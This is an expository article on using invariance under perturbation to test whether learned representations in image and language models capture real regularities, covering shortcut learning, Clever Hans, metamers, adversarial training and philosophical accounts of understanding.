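# Invariance Under Perturbation as a Test of Understanding in Learned Representations

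## Learned representations and how they are tested

Invariance under perturbation is a test of whether a machine-learning system has learned the task its builders intended, or only something that correlated with that task in its training examples. A tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, which is called a perturbation, and checks whether the system still answers correctly. Psychologists used the method on animals before computers were available, and researchers now apply it to image classifiers and language models.

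An image classifier, a program that names what a photograph shows, may label cows correctly when they stand on grass but fail when they stand on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports this kind of failure in a commercial labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

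The likely explanation is that most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program can do well by detecting grass. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a thought experiment about pictures of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. A network that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel" makes very few errors, so learning about the animals would barely improve its accuracy.

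### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its builders collect training data, which consists of inputs paired with correct answers, and a procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match those answers. A large enough network could do this by storing every example, so builders keep some examples out of training as held-out test data. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that success on the test data suggests the network has learned real regularities and not merely memorised its training pairs.

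High test accuracy does not show which regularities a model has learned. Dataset builders usually shuffle one collection and split it at random, so the training and test photographs come from the same source. A rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass give different answers only on photographs that contain one without the other, such as a cow on sand or a meadow with only sheep in it. Let ε be the share of such photographs in the source. If the cow rule is always right, the grass rule has an expected accuracy of 1 − ε on both the training and test data. At ε = 0, no test set from that source, however large, can distinguish the two rules. At ε = 0.02, the grass rule scores 98% on average, and an engineer would probably attribute the errors to blurry pictures.

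Some benchmarks create this situation on purpose. The images in Waterbirds are birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that the background matches the type of bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. A program that used only the background would score 95% on those images.

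*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape would also have worked on the training images, as would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People find shape the obvious rule, but the training data did not favor it over the other two.

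To tell such rules apart, a tester needs data from a source other than the training data. Beery and colleagues used photographs from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten of the cameras, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at the same cameras and on photographs from nine cameras that had supplied no training data. It mislabelled 19% of the animal photographs at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. When they cropped every photograph to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The background therefore caused some of the errors, but even after cropping, the error rate at new locations was more than double the rate at familiar ones.

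Newer systems have the same weakness. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted objects from photographs onto new backgrounds and tested 40 classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to find the worst assignment of backgrounds to objects, which put airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On new photographs, classifiers from the other half averaged 43.7% accuracy with that assignment, compared with 50.3% when the same objects and backgrounds were paired at random.

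Models that answer questions about images in ordinary language can also make mistakes when an object doesn't fit the scene. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a picture of an office. It identified a computer mouse but missed a prominent train. GPT-5 made no mistakes on 50 questions about objects that suited the scene. When questions about the same images went against the scene, it scored about 61, where 100 is perfect. The second set of questions named different objects, some perhaps harder to see, so the scene may not account for the entire drop.

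### From input to answer in two steps

A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and turns it into another list, starting from the pixels. Researchers often divide the layers into an early part r and a late part g, and write the whole network as

f = g ∘ r, that is, f(x) = g(r(x)).

The list of numbers r(x) is the network's representation of the input x. The function g is the readout, which turns the representation into an answer. In a typical image classifier, g is the last layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in r(x) for each label and outputs the label with the largest sum.

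The division matters because the error on the cow on the beach could come from either part. The representation r(x) may have lost whatever distinguishes a cow from a rock, or it may still contain that information while g gives too much weight to the missing grass. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the errors in Waterbirds came largely from g. They trained a network on a version in which the background matched the bird in every image. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network's representation therefore already contained the information about the birds. Retraining g alone, on a small set of images where the background did not predict the bird, greatly improved accuracy on the combinations the network had handled poorly.

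Some of what the network learned about birds may have come from its earlier training on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Smaller networks without this earlier training gave similar results, except when the misleading feature was both perfectly reliable in training and much simpler than the real one.

A language model fits the same formula. Its input x is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out the two parts. A stack of layers, usually of the design known as a transformer, computes r(x). The readout holds one list of numbers u_y for each token y in the vocabulary, and turns the match between lists into probabilities:

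p(y | x) = exp(r(x) · u_y) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x) · u_y′)

The product r(x) · u_y multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. After the words "The animal on the beach mooed, so it was a", a good representation gives a large product with the list for "cow". The split between r and g can also come before the last layer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) also uses "representation" for the activity at earlier layers, in which case the readout includes all the layers above.

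### Shifts, shortcuts and leaked questions

The move from meadow to beach is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system is trained under and those it is later used under. The beach photograph is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, only in its background. The cow's shape is a core feature, a property of the input that determines the right answer. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a surface correlation, which holds in the training data but not in general. Many papers use the term "spurious correlation" instead.

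A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface correlation. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

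Exact definitions of a spurious feature are harder to agree on than examples. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) counts a feature as spurious if the frequency with which it accompanies a given answer changes between training and test. Grass qualifies, since cows stood on it in training and on sand afterwards. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) also requires the feature to carry information during training that the core feature lacks. If a cow's shape already settles the label, grass adds no information and does not qualify, even when a network detects grass because green is easier to learn than a cow's outline. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no unified formal definition. Arjovsky and colleagues informally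 call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past, which is adequate for the cow example.

Models learn shortcuts from text as readily as from pictures. Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "A cow is standing on the beach", the sentence "An animal is outdoors" follows, "The beach is empty" contradicts it, and "The cow is lost" does neither. Geirhos and colleagues report that some models scored well on collections of such problems by detecting key words that went with particular answers. In a related task, picking the correct line of argument, the language model BERT beat chance by detecting the word "not", but it dropped to chance when researchers removed the superficial correlations from the data.

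A test can also mislead when a model's training data contains the test questions or near copies of them, a problem called contamination. If the beach photograph and its label were in the training data, a correct answer might show only that the network had stored that photograph. Language models are especially exposed because their training text comes from across the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the ways test questions enter that text.

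Near copies are hard to catch with string-matching filters. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for passages that pose a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. For an exercise on flattening a nested list, for instance, the training data contained different code that did the same job. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

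### Clever Hans

In 1904 the horse Clever Hans was famous in Germany for his arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof, and he also seemed able to read, spell and name musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst described showing the horse cards with numbers on them, sometimes when the questioner knew the number and sometimes when nobody present did. This difference should not matter to a horse that can read numbers. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. Shown an 8, he tapped 8 times in the first condition and 14 in the second. He got 29 of 31 sums right in the first condition and 3 of 31 in the second.

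The cards showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but not how. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 trials right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 trials right when he could. He wore the blinders in both sets, so discomfort does not explain the difference. Pfungst then found the signal by watching the owner, Mr von Osten, who involuntarily bent slightly forward after posing a problem and jerked his head slightly upward when the taps reached the right number.

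Audiences regularly saw Hans answer new questions, but these did not test his understanding because every questioner knew the answer. New photographs from the old collection have the same flaw, because every cow in them is on grass.

### Two claims

Perturbation tests are of interest because of two claims. The first is that generalisation, a system's success on new inputs, depends on representations capturing the right invariances. An invariance is something that stays the same under every change in a stated set, called the perturbation family. For the cow classifier, the family might contain every swap of background, and whatever marks the animal as a cow should stay the same under all of them. The invariances must be the right ones because that marker should not stay the same when a camel replaces the cow.

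Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on this idea, which looks for a representation on which the same readout is best in every setting. In the Waterbirds experiment, however, r encoded the background as well as the bird, and a new readout recovered most of the lost accuracy, so perhaps only the answer needs to be invariant.

The other claim is that competence under changed conditions is evidence of understanding. Freeborn holds that a system understands some property of a thing when it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in that thing and supports reliable predictions. These regularities must hold across the relevant family of perturbations. A classifier that identifies cows by detecting grass relies on a pattern in its photographs rather than a regularity in cows.

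A sceptic can object that a system might pass by using a cue the tester never thought of. Pfungst ran into this problem when he gave Hans 14 dates and asked for the day of the week. Hans got four right, but the horse's keeper was present and turned out to know the days on which those dates fell. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, the keeper did not know the days and Hans could not give them.

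## What it means for a representation to be invariant

Let Π be a perturbation family, such as every swap of the background behind a cow, and let πx be the photograph x after the swap π. A representation r is invariant under Π if

r(πx) = r(x) for every input x and every π in Π.

If a representation is invariant to swaps of background, the network's internal activity is exactly the same for a cow on grass, on sand or in a car park. That activity may still change when the cow turns its head, so calling a network "invariant" means little without naming the family of perturbations.

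Real networks almost never satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers settle for a small distance. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, treat two inputs as the same for a network when

‖r(πx) − r(x)‖ / ‖r(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, and δ is a small tolerance. Without the division, a network could look more invariant because all its numbers were small. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a related measure based on how much a network's activity varies as an image rotates, shifts or changes size. This measure gives separate figures for individual units and layers.

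### Equivariance, stable answers and selectivity

When a cow moves ten pixels to the right in a photograph, the activity in the early layers of a typical image network moves with it. This is equivariance: the representation changes, but in a predictable way that matches the change to the input. In symbols,

r(πx) = T_π r(x),

where T_π is a fixed operation on the representation, the same for every x. Invariance is the special case in which T_π does nothing. An equivariant representation still carries the cow's position, whereas an invariant one has lost it. Anyone who claims equivariance has to specify T_π as well as π, as Sevetlidis (2026) notes in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*.

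Stability of the final answer, f(πx) = f(x), is a different property. Testers often measure invariance this way, according to *SEIS* (2026), and doing so requires no access to the network's interior. But a stable answer doesn't show at which layer the change stopped having an effect, or whether the representation is invariant or is equivariant with a readout that ignores position. *SEIS* scores equivariance and invariance separately at each layer.

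Invariance alone is easy to achieve. Suppose r(x) = 0 for every photograph. This representation is invariant under every family, but it is useless because the readout receives the same input each time and can only give one answer. If half the photographs show cows, the readout will be right half the time. The constant representation lacks selectivity, which means responding differently to inputs that differ in what matters for the task. The representation r(x) = x keeps every difference between photographs and is invariant to none of them. A network can therefore be invariant without being accurate, and *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson et al., 2022) introduces measures that separate the two properties.

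Invariance becomes informative when a tester compares it with selectivity. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) studied how networks respond when an image is smoothly warped. Performance correlated strongly with stability under warping relative to stability under generic changes, but not with stability under warping alone. For 15 network designs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the error rate on new images was about 0.2√R, where R is the response to warping divided by the response to generic changes. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) applies a similar standard inside language and vision models, looking for parts of a representation that respond more to changes of meaning than to changes that preserve it.

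### An example with four pictures

An example shows how such a ratio works and which questions it leaves unanswered. Let s be the shape in a picture (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel) and b the background (1 for grass, 0 for sand). The task is to name the animal. Two networks represent the four possible pictures as follows.

| Picture | r₁ = (s, 0.2b) | r₂ = (0.2s, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) |
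| Cow on sand | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Camel on grass | (0, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| Camel on sand | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first network, changing the background moves the representation by 0.2 and changing the shape moves it by 1, so the ratio of background distance to shape distance is 0.2. In the second, the distances are 1 and 0.2, so the ratio is 5. The second network therefore represents a cow on sand as much closer to a camel on sand than to a cow on grass.

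A linear readout can still name the animal from either representation. For r₁, the rule is "cow if the first number is above 0.5", and for r₂ it is "cow if the first number is above 0.1". Both rules get all four pictures right without using the second number, so the answer is exactly invariant to the background even though neither representation is.

The ratio still matters in practice, partly because of noise. If blur can shift each number by up to 0.3, the first rule never fails, but the second can fail once the shift exceeds 0.1. The ratio also affects what a readout learns from biased data. Suppose the training pictures contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, and training places the boundary midway between the two points, perpendicular to the line joining them. For r₁, the rule becomes "cow if the first number plus 0.2 times the second is above 0.52". A cow on sand scores 1 and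 a camel on grass scores 0.04, so the readout labels both correctly. For r₂, the rule becomes "cow if 0.2 times the first number plus the second is above 0.52". Now the cow on sand scores 0.04 and the camel on grass scores 1, so both labels are wrong. The second network now detects grass instead of cows, but retraining the readout can fix this because the representation still contains everything needed to find the cow.

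The argument does not depend on these numbers. Sevetlidis starts with any representation r and readout g, and appends extra information q(x) to the representation:

r′(x) = (r(x), q(x)), with g′(u, v) = g(u).

The new readout ignores the addition, so the two networks give identical answers on every input. If q(x) records the background, r′ is not invariant to the background, even if r was. Correct answers alone, however many, therefore cannot show that a representation is invariant. It would be enough to also know that the readout gives a different output for every different representation, because an unchanged output would then imply an unchanged representation. A readout that outputs only the name of an animal is far from meeting this condition.

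A network with an added label is artificial, so Sevetlidis also compared networks trained on Waterbirds by five different methods, which reached similar average test accuracy, between 87.7% and 89.0% over ten runs each. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, identified the background 88.7% of the time with ordinary training and 82.1% with a method that passes the representation through a narrow layer. But the networks with the narrow layer did no better on the hardest combination of bird and background, averaging 55.2% against 59.0% for ordinary training. The highest average on that combination, 63.1%, came from a method that left the background as easy to identify as before. Individual runs varied by roughly ten percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain, but the results give no evidence that removing information about the background made the answers more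 robust.

### Too much invariance

Changing only the background of an image cannot reveal that a network also ignores the animal in it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for this fault, the opposite of oversensitivity, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They call a change "semantic" if it alters the answer of an ideal judge, such as a careful human, and "nuisance" if it does not. A network is excessively invariant when its output stays the same under semantic changes.

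To look for such changes, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns the numbers in a picture into an equally long list of other numbers without losing information. Some entries in the list are scores for the possible labels, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get a new picture. It looked like the second picture, but all its label scores were identical to those of the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. The invertible network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, comparable to the 28.7% and 30.4% of two common designs. An ordinary network, ResNet152, showed the same failure when the researchers adjusted pictures step by step until their scores approximately matched those of other pictures.

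The invertible network produces a different list of numbers for every picture, so the complete list is not invariant to any change in the picture. The excessive invariance arises only when the classifier uses the scores and ignores the other numbers. In a simpler test, the network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10 with 100% accuracy, but the researchers could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the ignored numbers, did not have this weakness, so those numbers contained the information that the first classifier did not use.

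Jacobsen and colleagues trace the fault to the usual training objective, which rewards scores that predict the label. Once a few features predict it well, the objective does not encourage the network to use the others, which is also how shortcuts arise. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the network to make that classifier fail, so that information about the label has to move into the scores.

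Excessive invariance can also result from training a network to be invariant. Adversarial examples are inputs with changes that people barely notice but that flip an image classifier's answer. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such changes during training and teaches the network to keep the correct label. The perturbation family is then a set of changes up to some size ε, for instance every change that shifts no pixel by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 1. But some changes within this limit may change which label is correct.

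*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) demonstrated this on handwritten digits. One of the tested networks had been mathematically proven to label at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit, using an automatic method that pushed each one towards a different digit. The network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched what people now saw in only about 60% of cases. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, the match rate fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit turns one digit into another.

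Five other defended networks also did badly on automatically altered digits that people read as a new number. They matched the human reading between 8% and 27% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Some of the changes were larger than the defences were meant to withstand, so not every error contradicts what was claimed for them. In a separate comparison, however, training against larger changes made networks steadily worse on such digits.

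Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning, so a smaller limit would not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and the other with faint noise added. Both copies are equally far from the original, so a rule based only on distance would make a network either ignore both changes or respond to both. They also prove that a distance which always ranks pictures with the same label as closer than pictures with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label any new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. So no simple formula gives the right perturbation family, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the task.

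These results concern final answers and can't be extended to earlier layers, where adversarial training may even have the opposite effect. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to make two pictures of different things produce nearly the same label scores in an adversarially trained network.

### Model metamers

The tests so far start with a chosen change to the input. A test can also start with the network and look for different inputs that it treats as the same. This idea comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are colours that look identical but consist of different wavelengths of light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for image and sound networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

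The researchers showed a network a natural photograph and recorded its activity at one stage of the network. Then they fed it random noise and gradually adjusted the noise, leaving the network unchanged, until the activity at that stage nearly matched the recording. The result is a model metamer of the photograph. Because each stage receives its input from the one before, a close match at one stage also produces a close match at all later stages, including the output. They kept a metamer only if the match was far better than for random pairs of inputs and the network gave it the same label as the original.

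People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition declined at later stages and was near chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The network, by construction, still recognised them. All ten standard image networks in the main experiments showed this pattern, as did two speech networks, whose late metamers sounded like noise to listeners trying to identify a word. People were no better at recognising metamers from networks trained without labels, although those networks are explicitly trained to represent different crops of a photograph similarly.

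Adversarial training made metamers from image networks significantly easier to recognise in every version tested, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs, and having only 16 categories to choose from makes recognition look better than it is. Feather said of adversarial training in MIT News's *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, "we don't really know why it has that effect". Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

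Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found no correlation between how recognisable the final-stage metamers were to humans and how well the networks handled out-of-distribution pictures, such as distorted photographs and silhouettes. This result is in tension with the claim that generalisation depends on the right invariances. Noise-like metamers may be so unlike real pictures that they have no bearing on such tests. Human recognition may also be the wrong standard for judging which invariances a classifier needs.

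The metamer test detects excessive invariance but not a lack of invariance. A constant representation would fail completely, because any noise would be a metamer of any photograph. But a network that copied its input would pass, since the only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself.

We can't directly test whether people have private invariances too, because nobody can adjust an image using a complete recording of someone's brain activity. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) uses an indirect test in which a viewer sees a scene and later judges whether a generated version of it is the same. An answer of "same" suggests that the viewer's mind represents the two scenes similarly.

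### The choice of images

A late stage has an enormous number of metamers for any photograph, and the search method affects which ones turn up. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) argues that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances. Some of those studies added a term to the search that favours smooth, natural-looking images, which makes a network's invariances look more human than they are.

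The researchers also synthesised images without any such term and asked people whether each one looked more like the photograph it matched or the noise it had started from. People chose the photograph about 5% of the time for a standard ImageNet network and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one. This doesn't contradict the imperfect recognition that Feather and colleagues found, because the comparison is easier than naming the object. The researchers then reversed the extra term, so that the search favoured images that look unlike the photograph but still match it inside the network. Nearly every network, including adversarially trained ones, then appeared to share almost nothing with human perception. A good score on ordinary metamers is therefore evidence about typical members of the set, but not about the worst ones.

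Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for the far edge of an invariance deliberately. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, picks a target unit, such as the output unit for "cup", and an image that excites it. It then looks for images that pull two measurements in different directions:

make ‖r_k(x) − r_k(x₀)‖ as large as possible, and |a(x) − a(x₀)| as small as possible.

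Here x₀ is the original image, r_k is the activity at a chosen earlier layer (or the pixels themselves), and a is the response of the target unit. The search works by trial and selection. It needs only the responses, not the network's inner equations, so in principle it can be used on neurons in a living brain.

For an adversarially trained network, stretching the pixels produced images further from the original than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The target unit's response fell by 34% on average, so the invariance was far from exact. Still, the most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size altered the response much more while leaving the image closer to the original. Testing only those standard changes would have missed most of the unit's invariance. Stretching the pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour,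 and stretching a late layer altered the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then tried to name what the images showed. As with metamers, images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall. But stretching in deeper layers made them harder to recognise and made the standard network's images easier, which narrowed the gap. Tausani and colleagues conclude that this form of adversarial training does not make a network's high-level invariances more understandable to people. The two methods sample different regions, since a metamer stays close to the original at the chosen layer and Stretch-and-Squeeze moves as far from it as possible. Stretch-and-Squeeze also makes its images with a generator trained on natural pictures, which probably makes both networks' invariances look less strange than they are.

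### Comparing networks with each other

Other networks can serve as the standard instead of human perception. When Feather and colleagues showed metamers from the late layers of one network to other networks, the other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise them. The metamers that were hard for people to recognise were largely the same ones that were hard for other networks, which suggests that many of these invariances are peculiar to a single network. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

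The 2022 paper by Nanda and colleagues turns this comparison into a score called STIR. For each photograph in a set, the method synthesises a partner that a reference network represents in nearly the same way. It then measures how similarly a second network represents the photographs and their partners. A score of 1 means the second network shares the invariance completely. The similarity measure is CKA, which researchers more often use to compare two networks' representations of the same ordinary images.

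The two uses of CKA can give very different results. The researchers trained two copies of one network on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization. On ordinary photographs, their representations were almost identical by CKA, at 0.967. STIR was about 0.6 in each direction, so each network was invariant to many changes that altered the other's representation. For two adversarially trained copies, STIR was about 0.94.

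The score also depends on which network is the reference. A standard network scored 0.51 on images that an adversarially trained network treated as the same, but with the roles reversed, the score was 0.41. When the search looked for images that one network treated as the same and the other did not, every pair of networks scored below 0.1, including the two adversarially trained copies that had agreed closely before.

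## Why understanding is expected to survive changed conditions

Perturbation tests are thought to reveal understanding because of an older idea in philosophy: a person who understands something can work out what would happen if it were different. James Woodward made this idea precise in *Making Things Happen* (2003), a book about explanation. In his view, an explanation has to answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. A clock repairer may know that a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing there and back. To explain this, she needs the relation between the period T, the length L and the strength of gravity g, which for small swings is

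T = 2π√(L/g).

Someone who knows the formula relating a pendulum's period to its length and to gravity can work out that a four-metre pendulum would take about four seconds to swing back and forth, and that a one-metre pendulum would take about five seconds on the Moon. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes to change the quantities in it. Here the period changes, but the formula still holds. The range of changes is limited, since the formula fails for wide swings.

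Other philosophers put more weight on the person who understands. Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, which means they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing exact calculations. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules sees at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A student who only puts numbers into a formula may get the right pressure without seeing this.

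Stephen Grimm describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of something depend on one another, which lets a person anticipate how a change in one part would affect the rest. Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so requires several abilities, including following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. Merely knowing why something is so doesn't require the last ability. If a mechanic tells you that your car overheated because the thermostat stuck, you know why it overheated, but you may still have no idea what a leaking radiator would do.

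Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use a similar example in *Why We Care About Understanding*. A novice driver knows the rule "if the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over". A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid circulating through the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so the mechanic can predict which repair will help.

All four accounts require success in unfamiliar cases, including cases where the right answer changes. De Regt also requires a theory and a trained scientist, and Hills requires explanations in one's own words. A cow classifier has no theory and gives no explanations, so it would not meet the requirements of either account, however well it recognised cows.

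### Freeborn's four requirements

Freeborn proposes a thinner account that could apply to a person, an organisation or a machine. It has four requirements: an internal model, tracking without memorising, bridge principles and derivation. One of his examples is a physics student who predicts how many nuclei remain in a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive form of barium. The student's internal model is the equation

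dN/dt = −λN,

where N is the number of nuclei left and λ is the decay rate. The model must be adequate, which means accurate enough for its purpose, but it may simplify. Real nuclei decay one at a time at random moments, while N in the equation falls smoothly.

The model must also track the property without memorising it, which means that relations inside the model match relations in the world. For example, the number of nuclei falls by about the same fraction in every equal stretch of time, both in the equation and in the sample. A list of past counts could be accurate without capturing this pattern.

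Bridge principles connect the model to the thing it is about. For the student, t is the time on the laboratory clock, N is the expected number of nuclei, and λ comes from a separate measurement. For a cow classifier, the bridge principles would include the camera and software that record a cow as pixels, and the rule that turns the largest score into the word "cow".

Finally, the system itself must be able to derive predictions from the model by a fixed procedure. The half-life of barium-137m is about 2.6 minutes, so the student can work out that about 250 of 1,000 nuclei will remain after 5.2 minutes.

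Bridge principles are part of the system, so the understanding belongs to the whole system and not to the network alone. Freeborn compares this with a common reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The reply is that the person and the book together understand Chinese.

Freeborn counts an interface as part of the system only if it is fixed at deployment, runs automatically and contributes to normal operation. This prevents outsiders from adding understanding that the system lacks. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards does not count, although it may provide evidence about the model inside. Under this rule, the Waterbirds network described earlier has a better claim to understanding once a retrained readout is installed. As first trained, it could not reliably derive the type of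 bird, even though a researcher could recover it from the representation.

### The robustness condition and compression

To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn proposes a robustness condition. Let ω be a situation in the world, such as a cow in a meadow, and let p̂(S, ω) be what the system S predicts about it. The family Π contains changes that preserve whatever determines the right answer. A system that has not merely memorised must satisfy

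p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, πω) for every ω in the intended domain and every π in Π.

The condition concerns the system's final answers, not its representations. The set of changes, Π, can alter the situation or how the system observes it, such as by using a different background or a different camera. Freeborn argues that a memorising system relies on accidental details of its training examples that will not survive these changes. He presents the condition as necessary for tracking, not as sufficient.

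He adds a second measure based on compression. Let L be the length of a description in bits, D the data and H a hypothesis about them. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(D | H) is the length of whatever remains to be described once the hypothesis is known. An example from Queloz and Beckmann, with some invented costs, shows how this works. An observer reports every hour whether it is raining, which takes 24 bits a day. The observer then notices that rain comes in six-hour bands. If there is exactly one band a day, its starting hour is enough, and that takes 5 bits. Suppose that stating the rule costs 200 bits. Over a year the total is 2,025 bits instead of 8,760. Over ten days the rule doesn't pay for itself, since it takes 250 bits instead of 240.

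The rule stays at 200 bits however many days pass, while a list of past weather grows every day. Freeborn treats this difference in length as a second sign that a system has not merely memorised. He expects compression and robustness to go together, because a short rule has no room for accidental details.

The grass detector is an exception, because "grass means cow" is a very short rule that compresses the training labels well. Freeborn acknowledges this in a footnote, describing shortcuts as compressing noise rather than signal. Compression therefore counts towards understanding only when the regularity holds across Π, so it can't replace the robustness condition.

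### Degrees of understanding

In Freeborn's account, a system understands more if it compresses more of the target's stable structure and its predictions hold under a wider range of changes. He illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Around 1600, Tycho Brahe had precise records of Mars's past positions and could estimate the ones in between. Kepler found that Mars moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so he could derive its positions from a simple shape. Newton showed that such ellipses follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

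Gauss's work gave a reason for the square. If a field spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space, at distance r it covers a sphere of area 4πr². At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong.

Queloz and Beckmann use the same history and point out that Newton's laws also cover moons, comets, tides and falling objects on Earth. Testing only predictions of Mars's position on new dates would therefore barely distinguish Kepler's understanding from Newton's. A better test would be to ask how the orbit would change if the Sun were heavier, which can be worked out from Newton's theory but not from Kepler's laws. Newton's laws have limits too, and fail for objects moving close to the speed of light.

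### Stable answers can be wrong

Like the constant representation described earlier, a program that answers "cow" to every photograph satisfies the robustness condition because its answer never changes. Freeborn's account still excludes it, because an adequate model must also make accurate predictions. If a stable system is right about ω and π does not change the right answer, the system is also right about πω. A correct answer about a cow in a meadow therefore carries over to the same cow on every background in Π, but so does a wrong answer.

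Accuracy has to be measured on situations where the right answer varies. If 95% of the photographs show cows, a program that always answers "cow" is 95% accurate and completely stable. It would fail some what-if questions like Woodward's, because some of them replace the cow with a camel.

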